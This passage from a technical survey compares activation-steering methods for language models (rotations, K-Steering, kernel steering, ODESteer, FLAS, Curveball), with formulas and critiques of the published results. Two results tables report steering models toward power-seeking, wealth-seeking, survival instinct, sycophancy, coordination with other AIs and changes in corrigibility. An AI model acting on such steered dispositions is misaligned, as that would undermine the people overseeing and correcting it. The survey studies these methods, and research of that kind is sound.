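| 0.4 | 0.87 | 32.44 | 48.83 | 96.52 | 47.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 33.90 | 59.20 | 91.71 | 54.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 37.09 | 75.44 | 71.56 | 53.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 44.43 | 93.56 | 25.34 | 23.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 46.15 | 96.93 | 11.73 | 11.37 |

Multiple-choice accuracy keeps rising while the written answers become useless. The prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain, and such a reply counts as truthful but uninformative. Strong steering probably produces many of these replies. The norm is the same in every row, so preserving it did not prevent the loss. The "Rest kept" column suggests that the loss happens because a large rotation removes most of the activation's information about the question.

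A stricter gate may help. On a Qwen model with β = 0.3, the combined score for written answers stayed stable up to α = 1, while the same rotation without a gate lowered it sharply beyond α = 0.6.

The number of edited layers also matters for written answers. On the chat version of Llama, editing three layers instead of one raised the combined score from 52.16 to 74.43, with almost no change in multiple-choice accuracy. Editing a fourth layer lowered both.

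On other multiple-choice benchmarks, the same model improved from 83% to 95% at picking plausible causes and effects, and from 74.7% to 89.1% at picking story endings. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, rose only from 60.6% to 62.1%. You et al. computed a new μ from each benchmark's own training questions, so the MMLU result doesn't show whether steering for truthfulness leaves general knowledge intact.

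### The case for keeping the norm

Supporters of rotation argue that a model stores concepts in an activation's direction, so changing the activation's length risks damage for no benefit. You et al. found that activations at the end of true and false answers had average lengths within 1% of each other at every layer of a Llama model.

They also compared rotation and addition by effective rank, which measures how many independent directions a set of activations occupies. When both methods lowered the effective rank equally, multiple-choice accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher with ungated rotation than with addition. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) likewise reports that a rotation protected models against harmful requests better than a matched additive edit.

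Angles are also easier to compare across layers, because a 30° rotation turns an activation by the same amount at any depth. Vu and Nguyen found that activation norms grow roughly exponentially with depth, so adding a vector of fixed length turns a late activation much less than an early one.

But these experiments don't isolate the effect of the norm, because replacing addition with rotation also changes how far each activation turns. For example, a straight step along the tangent turns an activation less than an arc of the same length.

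### Separating angle from length

The study by Aparin and Gaintseva does isolate the norm. If w is the unit direction of the part of a that is perpendicular to μ, their general edit is

f(a) = λ‖a‖(qμ + √(1 − q²) w),

where q is the target cosine with μ and λ scales the length. Setting λ = 1 preserves the norm. They edited one layer, three-quarters of the way through each model, in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tests covered truthfulness, toxicity and two sets of sentiment data.

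The probe results support the first half of the argument for rotation. Scaling all activations to length 1 changed probe accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance.

The second half of the argument, that the norm should therefore stay fixed, has less support. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unedited model's, and the average gain on the steered task in percentage points.

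| Target cosine q | Perplexity, λ = 1 | Perplexity, λ = 1.2 | Task gain, λ = 1 | Task gain, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

Aparin and Gaintseva emphasise that lengthening activations by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 at q = 0.7. However, the steered model's perplexity was still 84 times its normal level, which makes it unusable, and the task gain was smaller than at q = 0.3. At q = 0.3, where steering already achieves most of its benefit, the length makes no practical difference. These edits also had no gate, so they changed every token of the Wikipedia text. A gated method would probably raise perplexity less.

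Ordinary addition lengthens activations. If the activation a is perpendicular to μ, adding enough of μ to reach a cosine of q multiplies the norm by 1/√(1 − q²), an increase of 5% at q = 0.3 and 40% at q = 0.7. When Aparin and Gaintseva chose the amount to add for each token so that addition and rotation reached the same q, addition had lower perplexity and higher MMLU scores than rotation at large q.

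Adding one fixed vector gave almost the same results with or without restoring the original norm afterwards. At high strengths, rotating every activation by the same angle raised perplexity far more than adding a vector and restoring the norm, although both edits preserve the norm. How the rotation angle varies across tokens therefore seems to matter more than whether the norm is preserved.

The first token of a prompt may account for some of this. In Llama and Qwen models, its activation has a far larger norm than those of other tokens. Adding a fixed vector therefore barely changes its direction, but rotating by a fixed angle turns it as far as any other activation. Leaving the first token unedited would test this explanation.

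### What each view can explain

The argument for preserving the norm explains why rotations can steer at all and why angles transfer better between layers than raw strengths do, but not why a longer activation in the same direction sometimes works better. A model with separate settings for angle and length can describe that result, but the reason is still uncertain.

Multiplying an activation by λ doesn't change each component's share of it, and the normalisation before the next layer removes λ almost exactly, since N(λa) ≈ N(a). The next layer therefore computes almost the same output. This seems inconsistent with Aparin and Gaintseva's suggestion that a longer activation has more capacity, leaving room for other information beside the steered concept.

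Length does change the sum, because the layer adds its output to λa instead of a. With a larger λ, that output is a smaller share of the total. After a strong edit, later layers may respond badly to the unusual direction, and a longer activation would reduce the effect of their response. This would explain why length matters mainly at large angles, but nobody has tested it directly. One test would be to shrink the later layers' outputs while keeping λ = 1.

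The same reasoning suggests that the right choice of length depends on where the edit happens. In the residual stream, the next normalisation step removes the vector's length before the following layer receives it, so an engineer can keep λ = 1 and try 1.1 or 1.2 if a large rotation hurts fluency. Angular Steering edits activations after normalisation, so a change in length changes the size of the input to attention and the MLP. This gives a stronger reason to preserve the norm there.

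## Following the gradient of a learned score

HPR, Spherical Steering and CLAS adjust how far each activation moves, but each relies on a single direction per layer, taken from a probe or a difference in means. For the direction to vary as well, an engineer can learn a score s(a) that is high for wanted activations and low for unwanted ones, and then move each activation uphill:

f(a) = a + η∇s(a).

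The gradient ∇s(a) points in the direction in which the score rises fastest at a, and η is the step size. If the score is a linear probe, s(a) = θ·a, the gradient is θ everywhere and the edit adds an ordinary steering vector. The direction depends on the input only when the score is nonlinear.

### K-Steering: a classifier for several attributes

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, use a small neural network as the score. Their method, K-Steering, controls several attributes at once, such as a tone that is both expert and concise. They train an MLP with two hidden layers of 256 units on activations from the last token of labelled texts. The network outputs one logit per attribute. To steer, they compute the loss

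L(a) = mean logit of the attributes to avoid − mean logit of the attributes to add

and replace a with a − α∇L(a). They can repeat this step, recomputing the gradient and shrinking α each time.

The network's hidden units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Each logit is therefore affine within any region where the same units are active, so its gradient is constant there. In effect, K-Steering stores many steering vectors, and the activation determines which one applies.

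Oozeer and colleagues call the network a multi-label classifier, but they train it with a loss that treats the attributes as mutually exclusive. K-Steering combines the attributes only in L, which is an average, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. A single step towards two attributes is therefore exactly the average of the two separate steps. Engineers usually combine steering vectors the same way, but K-Steering computes the vectors afresh at each activation. It can respond to interactions between attributes during steering only if it takes more than one step, and the main experiments used a single step.

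For those experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote two sets of questions. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that suit six conversational tones, and DebateMix has 978 that suit ten debating styles. One baseline was the difference in means, averaged over the target attributes. The other was DCT, which finds 256 steering vectors without labels. For every combination of attributes, a binary search found the largest steering strength at which GPT-4o-mini still rated the text coherent. The table shows how much steering raised the probability of the target attributes, according to a separate classifier on the model's final layer.

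| Target attributes | Method | ToneBank, OLMo-2-7B | ToneBank, Llama-3.2-3B | ToneBank, Mistral-7B | DebateMix, OLMo-2-7B | DebateMix, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Difference in means | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 1 | DCT | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 1 | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Difference in means | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
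| 2 | DCT | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Difference in means | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | DCT | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 3 | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

K-Steering has the highest score in 13 of the 15 comparisons and ties in one. Another method scores higher on Mistral with two attributes, although the paper's text reports K-Steering as the best there. The clearest gains are for single attributes. With three attributes, the case K-Steering was designed for, no method raises the probability by more than 0.09.

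The measure also favours K-Steering. The classifier that scores the results has the same architecture and labels as the one that supplies the gradient, and following a classifier's gradient is a standard way to produce inputs that it misclassifies. Oozeer and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the text itself, on the 15 attribute combinations where the classifier's scores differed most between K-Steering and the difference in means. K-Steering got the higher rating in 10 of them. If both methods were equally likely to get the higher rating, K-Steering would do at least that well 15% of the time.

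K-Steering's advantage over the difference in means disappeared when both methods edited every layer. On six pairs of debating styles, where the model was steered towards one style and away from the other, K-Steering averaged 0.75 on a score that combines strength, success and coherence, and the difference in means averaged 0.78. Letting K-Steering take up to ten steps instead of one didn't help. It averaged 0.73, although the multi-step search covered a narrower range of strengths. More steps did help when each step was small.

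In a test for side effects on 171 MMLU questions, K-Steering left average accuracy exactly unchanged, at 57.9% on OLMo and 57.3% on Llama, whether it targeted one, two or three attributes. Averaged steering vectors lowered accuracy by up to 4.5 points. The K-Steering result looks too good, because an edit strong enough to change a debating style would normally change a few answers. One possible cause is that the algorithm averages L over all token positions. Oozeer and colleagues intend this to take the whole text into account, but the classifier processes each position separately, so averaging only divides each token's push by the number of tokens. The MMLU prompts were long because they included three worked examples, so each token may have received only a tiny push. Summing L over positions would remove this dependence on length.

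### A reflection whose mirror moves

Oozeer and colleagues also use the classifier to remove an attribute, with a Householder reflection whose normal v is the gradient of the unwanted attribute's logit at a. Each activation therefore has its own mirror, whereas HPR uses one per layer. On Llama-3.2-3B, the reflection beat directional ablation along the difference in means on six of ten debating styles. On the six tones, it tied once and lost five times, with the largest gap on the expert tone (0.43 against 0.70). The methods differ in operation as well as direction, because ablation removes a component and reflection reverses it. Reflecting along the difference in means would show whether the learned direction helps.

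The reflection has no gate, so it raises the unwanted logit for activations where v·a is already negative, at least while the gradient stays the same.

One gradient step takes little computation compared with running the model. With 4,096 coordinates, a forward and a backward pass through the classifier take about 2 million multiplications per token, while a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 7 billion. Preparing the classifier takes more work. *ORBIT* (2026), which steers several attributes with rotations and no training, describes K-Steering as giving up flexibility for expressive power. Adding an eleventh debating style means retraining the classifier, while a new steering vector needs only its own examples.

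### A score made from similarities

In *Kernelized Activation Steering*, Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) build a nonlinear score without training a network. They start from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two activations are and equals the dot product φ(x)·φ(y) for some feature map φ. The vector φ(x) can have far more coordinates than x, even infinitely many.

Let p₁, …, pₘ be the wanted examples and q₁, …, qₙ the unwanted ones. The difference in means in the feature space is

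V = (1/m) Σ φ(pᵢ) − (1/n) Σ φ(qⱼ).

The score is the dot product of φ(a) with V. Expanding it replaces every product of features with a kernel value, so nobody has to compute φ:

s(a) = (1/m) Σ k(a, pᵢ) − (1/n) Σ k(a, qⱼ).

This score is the average similarity to the wanted examples minus the average similarity to the unwanted ones. With the linear kernel k(x, y) = x·y, the score becomes a·(μ₊ − μ₋), whose gradient is μ₊ − μ₋, so the difference in means is a special case.

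Abdullaev and colleagues mostly use the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Its gradient with respect to x is k(x, y)(y − x)/σ², which gives

g(a) = (1/σ²) [(1/m) Σ k(a, pᵢ)(pᵢ − a) − (1/n) Σ k(a, qⱼ)(qⱼ − a)],

f(a) = a + η g(a)/‖g(a)‖.

Each wanted example pulls the activation towards itself and each unwanted example pushes it away. The force is strongest at a distance of σ and fades for examples much nearer or further away. Dividing by ‖g(a)‖ makes η the distance the activation moves. An optional penalty keeps the result close to the original activation, but it has no effect on the first step, and most of the experiments take only one step.

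### Groups with the same mean

In the four-point example, the wanted points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the unwanted points are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The linear score is zero everywhere, so it can't separate the two groups. A Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 separates them, with a score of about 0.37 at both wanted points and −0.37 at both unwanted ones.

The general reason is that average Gaussian similarity to a group is, apart from a constant factor, the group's density after blurring. A linear kernel retains only the mean, whereas Gaussian blurring weakens fine detail but never removes it completely. With unlimited data, the Gaussian score is therefore zero everywhere only if the two groups have identical distributions. Statisticians use the same score, called maximum mean discrepancy, to test whether two samples come from the same distribution.

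A Gaussian kernel isn't the only option for groups with equal means. The kernel (x·y + c)² has the gradient

2(M₊ − M₋)a + 2c(μ₊ − μ₋),

where M₊ and M₋ are the averages of ppᵀ and qqᵀ over the two groups. It detects differences in spread and correlation, including the one in the four-point example, and before rescaling it is an affine edit. It would miss two groups that differ only in finer structure.

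A score can detect a difference that one gradient step doesn't correct. At (1, −1), the two wanted points influence the Gaussian gradient equally, and it points straight at (0, 0), where both the score and the gradient are zero. The influence is unequal at the nearby activation (1, −0.8), and a step of length 2 from there leads to about (0.19, 1.03). There the gradient points almost directly right, and a second step of length 0.8 ends near (0.99, 1.07), close to a wanted point.

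The update also has no gate, so it moves activations that are already wanted. A step of length 2 moves the wanted point (1, 1) to (2.41, 2.41) and lowers its score from 0.37 to 0.07. Abdullaev and colleagues prove that a sufficiently short step always raises the score, but they tune η instead of using the proven limit, which can be much smaller than necessary.

In high dimensions, the Gaussian update can also reduce to adding a fixed steering vector. Abdullaev and colleagues set σ to the median distance between examples. If nearly all distances are close to σ, as often happens with thousands of coordinates, nearly every kernel value is about 0.61. The terms in a then cancel, leaving g(a) ≈ 0.61(μ₊ − μ₋)/σ². An engineer can check for this by computing the cosine between g(a) and the difference in means on held-out activations. If it is always near 1, the kernel adds nothing to the direction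 given by the difference in means.

### The six-behaviour test

Abdullaev and colleagues compared methods on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, using multiple-choice questions about six behaviours. They kept 50 questions per behaviour for validation and 50 for testing, and used the rest as examples. They used the validation questions to choose the layer (22 or 23) and the steering strength. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that shows the behaviour, under a system prompt that discourages it. The fixed vector is the difference in means, and CHaRS is another nonlinear method, based on clustering.

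| Behaviour | Unsteered | Fixed vector | Curveball | CHaRS | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 8.69 | 39.51 | 27.48 | 35.58 | 40.19 |
| Corrigibility | 0.05 | 33.82 | 35.13 | 38.84 | 43.45 |
| Hallucination | 23.97 | 43.97 | 26.04 | 25.83 | 55.01 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 1.29 | 49.56 | 51.35 | 50.97 | 58.48 |
| Survival instinct | 43.68 | 43.56 | 43.76 | 43.76 | 43.83 |
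| Sycophancy | 53.18 | 53.47 | 53.57 | 53.64 | 53.69 |

The kernel method beat the fixed vector by 9 to 11 points on corrigibility, hallucination and immediate reward. Its lead on coordination was less than a point, and no method changed survival instinct or sycophancy. With 50 questions, the sampling error of a single score can be as large as seven points, but the differences between methods are more reliable because all of them were tested on the same questions.

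Abdullaev and colleagues caution that their comparisons may disadvantage Curveball. Its creators fitted it on 1,500 to 2,000 activations, but it had only 256 in the refusal test that accompanies this one. Its low scores may therefore be due more to its need for data than to its design.

The lead over the fixed vector depends on the prompt. For hallucination, it persists at 54.79% against 47.23% with no system prompt and 53.49% against 44.53% with an encouraging one. For the other five behaviours, the lead is at most 2.4 points in either case.

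Kernel steering may have produced much of the table's results by scrambling the model's preferences. Each question has two answers, so scrambling would pull the probability towards 50%. Across the six behaviours and three prompts, 11 of the 18 unsteered probabilities are below 50%, and after kernel steering these end up between 36% and 60%. The other seven start above 50%, and none moves by more than about half a point. For six of those seven, the search selected a step of 0.1 or less, compared with 250 to 435 where steering had a large effect, so longer steps did no better on the validation questions. Survival instinct doesn't fit this explanation well, since it started at 44% and stayed there. Repeating the test with steps of the same length in random directions would show how much of the effect is disruption.

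The kernel method made the model 1.5% slower on 50 of these questions, compared with 0.35% for the fixed vector. Both edited a single token, so editing every generated token would slow the model more. The kernel method also has to keep all the examples in memory, and a smaller approximation with 64 reference points gave mixed results.

### ODESteer: ten small steps

A single long step follows the gradient at the starting point, even if the best direction changes along the way. Zhao and colleagues designed ODESteer to take many short steps and recompute the direction at each one. As the steps get shorter, the path approaches the solution of an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which gives the method its name.

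Their score is the logarithm of a density ratio,

s(a) = log(p₊(a)/p₋(a)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the densities of wanted and unwanted activations. If both groups are Gaussian with the identity matrix as their covariance, the gradient is μ₊ − μ₋, the difference in means again. Zhao and colleagues avoid this assumption by estimating the ratio with logistic regression on 8,000 random features, which approximate products of pairs of coordinates. They scale each activation to length 1 before computing the features. The edit then takes ten steps of length T/10 along the normalised gradient.

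T is the total length of the path, so suitable values depend on the scale of a model's activations and do not transfer well between models. Zhao and colleagues used 3 to 4 for Mistral and 20 to 23 for Falcon, and Dalili and colleagues used 13 to 16 for Qwen.

Zhao and colleagues compared ODESteer with a one-step version and with a fixed vector from a linear probe to see what the extra steps contribute. Across three models, the one-step version scored 6 to 12 points higher than the fixed vector on written TruthfulQA answers, and taking ten steps added only 1.1 to 1.8 points more. The pattern was the same for helpfulness and toxicity, with small gains from the extra steps in every case. So the nonlinear score accounts for more than 80% of ODESteer's improvement in truthfulness over the probe, and an engineer who needs speed could start with one step.

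Even that share may not come from the products of coordinates. The features approximate the kernel (0.1 x·y + 1)², which expands to 1 + 0.2 x·y + 0.01(x·y)². For activations of length 1, the squared term is at most a twentieth the size of the linear term, so it matters only if the regression gives it large weights. The share could instead come from scaling the activations, which is itself nonlinear and is not part of the fixed-vector method. The right control would be a linear probe trained on scaled activations, with the gradient taken through the scaling.

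The scaling may also explain why shorter steps help. A score that depends only on an activation's direction has a gradient perpendicular to the activation. If ODESteer's gradient includes the scaling, one step of length T adds T² to the squared norm, while ten steps of length T/10 add only T²/10 in total. Part of the gain from extra steps could come from keeping the norm closer to its original value rather than from following a curved path.

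Zhao and colleagues prove that the score almost always rises along the exact path, and they confirmed this on 100 unwanted activations. They conclude that every activation eventually enters the region where the score is positive and stays there. An activation that enters the region does stay, but the proof doesn't guarantee that every activation enters it, because a score can rise forever and still level off below zero. The proof also concerns only the learned score, so it can't show that the model's behaviour improves.

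### FLAS: learning the path directly

Some useful edits can't follow any score uphill. Moving a weekday to the next one seven times returns it to its starting point, but a score that rose at every step would have to end higher than it began. FLAS, the method of Jin and colleagues, avoids this restriction by learning the direction of movement itself. With N steps and a total time T, it computes

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + (T/N) v(aₖ, kT/N, c),

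where c is a written description of the wanted concept and v is a network with the structure of one transformer layer. The network combines the activation with the description and with the activations of earlier tokens, so the push can differ between tokens. In a sample of steered texts, the total displacements at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29.

In FLAS, Jin and colleagues insert the edited activation into the frozen model and train v to make the desired text more probable, using about 16,000 concepts and no examples of unwanted text. K-Steering and ODESteer instead edit activations to improve a classifier's score, which can more easily rise without any change in the text. During FLAS training, T varies at random between 0.5 and 2 so that it can later set the steering strength. A penalty discourages different concepts from sharing one direction.

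Jin and colleagues tested different numbers of steps on Gemma-2-2B with concepts not used in training. An AI judge rated each response on its fluency and on how well it expressed the concept and followed the instruction. The combined score ranges from 0 to 2.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.837 | 0.970 | 1.015 | 0.981 | 1.011 | 1.020 |

The second step matters a great deal, the third adds a little, and the rest make no clear difference. In the ten-step version, the paths bend. At larger values of T, the late steps point in similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.7, while the cosine similarities between early and late steps are below 0.25.

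Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that effective steering needs curved paths, but the next layer receives only the final activation, so a single displacement from start to finish would have the same effect. The extra steps may help because they make that displacement easier to compute. Three steps apply the network three times in a row, which amounts to a deeper network with shared weights. Adding blocks while keeping three steps brought no improvement, but those versions were already deep, so the result doesn't rule out depth as the explanation. Training three blocks with a single step would separate the effect of depth from that of curvature.

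FLAS slows generation because it runs the network at every step for each generated token. With three steps, generation took 1.52 times as long as normal on Gemma-2-2B and 1.39 times as long on Gemma-2-9B. Jin and colleagues expect optimised code to reduce the overhead to about 25–30% on the smaller model and 18–22% on the larger. Each base model requires its own network, with 98 million trainable parameters for Gemma-2-2B and 255 million for Gemma-2-9B. Once the network is trained, a new concept requires only a written description, whereas K-Steering, the kernel method and ODESteer all require labelled examples.

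## Steering in a transformed space and mapping back

Gradient methods vary the push by recomputing it at every activation. A single fixed vector can have the same effect if the engineer adds it in different coordinates. Let φ be an invertible map, which turns each activation a into a code φ(a) and never gives two activations the same code. The edit encodes the activation, adds a fixed vector v to the code, and decodes the result:

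f(a) = φ⁻¹(φ(a) + αv).

If φ is affine, with φ(a) = Wa + b, the edit reduces to a + αW⁻¹v, which is ordinary steering with the vector W⁻¹v. If φ is nonlinear, a straight path between codes can become a curved path between activations.

### One shift, many directions

Applying φ to both sides gives φ(f(a)) = φ(a) + αv. Differentiating this with respect to α at α = 0, using the chain rule, gives J(a) · df/dα = v, where J is the Jacobian of φ. For small α, the displacement is therefore

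f(a) − a ≈ αJ(a)⁻¹v.

The vector v is the same for every input, but J(a)⁻¹ changes with the activation.

For example, the map φ(x, y) = (x, y − x²) has the inverse φ⁻¹(u, w) = (u, w + u²). The table shows the effect of adding (1, 0) to three codes.

| Activation | Code | Shifted code | Edited activation | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
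| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 4) | (1, 3) |

All three activations start on the parabola y = x² and stay on it. Adding (1, 1) directly to the activations would take (−1, 1) to (0, 2) and (1, 1) to (2, 2), both off the curve. Even with a nonlinear φ, however, some edits are still ordinary steering. For example, adding (0, 1) to the codes raises y by 1 everywhere.

As an attribute gets stronger, activations follow a curve that is almost straight over short distances. Butt and colleagues traced this curve in text-to-image models with a learned decoder. The share of the variation that a straight line couldn't explain grew with the range covered, reaching 25% for hair curliness and 14% for facial expression.

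An exactly invertible φ also has two limitations. First, if αv isn't zero, the edit moves every activation, because φ(a) + αv can't equal φ(a), so it disturbs activations that were already wanted unless the engineer adds a gate. Second, repeating the edit can never return an activation to its starting point, because each repetition adds another αv to the code. No choice of φ can therefore reproduce the cycle of weekdays, which a simple rotation can.

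### A definition of a nonlinear feature

*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) uses the same edit to extend the idea of a feature. In the linear case, the rows of an orthogonal matrix W are the feature directions vᵢ, so coordinate i of Wa is vᵢ·a, the strength of feature i. Adding αᵢ to that coordinate and applying W⁻¹ gives a + αᵢvᵢ. Kim replaces W with an invertible nonlinear map φ and treats each coordinate of φ(a) as a feature. Activations with the same value of a linear feature lie on a flat surface, but for a nonlinear feature this surface can be curved. In the example above, y − x² is a nonlinear feature, and the points where it has a given value form a parabola.

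To learn φ, Kim uses interchange interventions. Each one encodes an activation that has the feature and one that lacks it, copies the feature's coordinate from the first code to the second, and decodes the result. The training loss depends on what the frozen model does with the decoded activation. At run time, the edit sets the coordinate to its average over the wanted examples instead of adding a constant. An activation that already has this value does not change, so the edit avoids the first limitation.

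### How Curveball builds its codes

Curveball, the method of Raval and colleagues, computes its codes with kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA). Ordinary PCA describes each point by its coordinates along the directions in which the data vary most. Kernel PCA does this in the feature space of a kernel, using only similarities between activations. Curveball uses the polynomial kernel (x·y + γ)ᵖ, with p = 2 or 3, to capture the overall shape of the data instead of small neighbourhoods.

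The method has three steps:

1. Compute the similarities between all pairs of training activations and keep the 20 strongest components. The code of any activation is then a list of 20 numbers, each a weighted sum of its similarities to the training activations.
2. Subtract the average code of the unwanted examples from that of the wanted ones, and scale the difference to length 1. Call the result ẑ.
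3. During generation, encode the last token's activation, add αẑ, and decode.

Twenty numbers can't determine thousands of coordinates, so the decoder ψ is only an approximate inverse. One version takes a weighted average of the training activations aᵢ, giving more weight to those whose codes zᵢ are close to the target code z:

ψ(z) = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖²/2σ²).

Another version uses kernel ridge regression. Raval and colleagues say they used ridge regression for real activations, but they also say the weighted average was more stable for steering, so it is worth trying both when reproducing the results.

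Decoding alone would discard everything the 20 numbers leave out. Curveball therefore computes the residual r = a − ψ(φ(a)) before steering and adds it back afterwards:

f(a) = ψ(φ(a) + αẑ) + r = a + [ψ(φ(a) + αẑ) − ψ(φ(a))].

Adding the residual back leaves the activation unchanged at α = 0, however poor the decoder is. But the residual keeps its original direction when the activation moves along a curve. Suppose the decoder reproduces a circle of radius 1 and the activation is (1.2, 0). The reconstruction is (1, 0) and the residual is (0.2, 0). If steering moves the reconstruction a quarter of the way round the circle to (0, 1), adding the residual gives (0.2, 1). The residual now points along the circle instead of away from it.

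With this correction, only the decoder can make the displacement depend on the input. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) uses the same correction with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation with a few active features out of many. Sparse autoencoders usually have an affine decoder, so the difference between the two reconstructions is the same for every activation. The procedure then reduces to adding a fixed vector, even though the encoder is nonlinear.

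The weighted average also limits how far Curveball can move an activation. As α grows, nearly all the weight goes to the training activation whose code lies furthest along ẑ. Every input then gets the same reconstruction, and the steered activations differ only in their residuals.

### Curveball's results by behaviour and model

Raval and colleagues tested Curveball at one layer each of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. The first four rows of the table show the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matches a behaviour. The other four show the increase in a judge model's score (out of 100) for a trait in written responses. The fixed vector is the difference in means.

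| Behaviour or trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, fixed vector | Phi, Curveball | Phi, fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
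| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball outperforms the fixed vector in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but in only three of the eight comparisons on written traits, with one tie. On Llama, the average trait gain is 49 points with the fixed vector and 28 with Curveball. The paper's claim that Curveball consistently outperforms linear steering therefore holds only for the multiple-choice questions.

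On Phi, fixed vectors barely changed the model's multiple-choice answers but raised its trait scores by 61 to 90 points, so they could steer it. The strengths tried may have been too low for the multiple-choice vectors. One unit of α is also a different distance in code space than in activation space, so using the same range of α for both methods would not make the comparison fair. Plotting the fixed vector's effect against its strength would show whether the effect was still rising at the highest value tried.

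The 93-point gain for corrigibility is possible only if the unedited model gave the corrigible answer a probability of at most 6.6%. That is surprisingly low for a chat model answering questions such as how it feels about a planned update. Perhaps Phi rarely began its reply with an answer letter, and steering made it do so. Reporting the probability of the other answer would show whether this happened.

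Raval and colleagues report no measure of fluency for either method. A response can score 100 for rudeness and still be repetitive or fail to answer the question, so the trait scores don't show that the steered text was usable.

They also tested both methods on artificial activations on spheres of different curvature in a 512-dimensional space. At high curvature, Curveball's edited points were about a third as far from the data as those moved by a fixed vector. But they increased the curvature by shrinking the sphere, and used strengths of up to 20 for every sphere. A fixed vector overshoots a small sphere more easily than a large one, whereas Curveball's weighted average can't leave the range of the data. Scaling the strengths to the size of the sphere would separate the effect of curvature from that of overshooting.

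### When Curveball is worth trying

Raval and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't require generating text. For each unwanted training activation, they measure how far Curveball moves it and how far away its wanted partner is, then take the rank correlation between the two distances. In their analysis of Llama, the correlation was 0.54 for self-awareness, 0.43 for power-seeking and 0.38 for wealth-seeking, the three behaviours on which Curveball beat the fixed vector. It was −0.42 for corrigibility, where Curveball lost, and between 0 and 0.14 for the four traits, where Curveball lost on three. The pattern is promising, but eight concepts on one model aren't enough to set a threshold.

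A steering direction that varies with the input is weaker evidence that a nonlinear method steers better. For corrigibility on Llama, small steps in code space produced pushes that fell into distinct groups when compared with the difference in means. Curveball was therefore adapting its direction to the input, as intended, but the fixed vector still did better on this behaviour.

The method needs far more examples than a steering vector does. Raval and colleagues had a language model write 2,067 to 4,889 contrasting examples per concept, and fitted kernel PCA on up to 2,000 of the resulting activations.

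The fitted activations must also stay in memory, because encoding compares each new activation with all of them. With 2,000 stored activations of 2,048 coordinates, one encoding takes about 4 million multiplications, and so does each of the two decodings. The total is roughly 1% of the computation a billion-parameter model does per token. Raval and colleagues warn that Curveball may slow generation, but they give no timings.

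### Networks with an exact inverse

An engineer can avoid the approximate decoder by building φ from parts that are easy to undo. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes a common part, the coupling layer. It splits a vector into two halves, a₁ and a₂, leaves the first half alone, and uses it to scale and shift the second:

u = a₁, w = exp(s(a₁)) ⊙ a₂ + t(a₁),

where ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. The inverse is a₁ = u and a₂ = exp(−s(u)) ⊙ (w − t(u)). The functions s and t can be arbitrary neural networks, because decoding evaluates them again and never has to invert them. The parabola map is a coupling layer with s = 0 and t(x) = −x². A full network stacks several layers and changes which half stays fixed.

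Such a network can't compress its input. *V2TATC* (2026), which uses coupling layers to translate between air traffic controllers' speech and aircraft trajectories, notes that these layers preserve the number of dimensions. An activation with 4,096 coordinates therefore needs a code of the same size, while Curveball's code has only 20.

Kim uses an invertible residual network instead. Each block computes φ(a) = a + g(a), where g is a network whose outputs for any two inputs are at most L times as far apart as the inputs, with L below 1. The inverse has no formula, but repeating a ← z − g(a) converges to the activation a for which φ(a) = z. Each repetition multiplies the error by L or less, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most 7 repetitions when L = 0.5 and 44 when L = 0.9.

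The same bound limits how much a single block can change the direction of the push. From the definition of the edit,

αv = [f(a) − a] + [g(f(a)) − g(a)],

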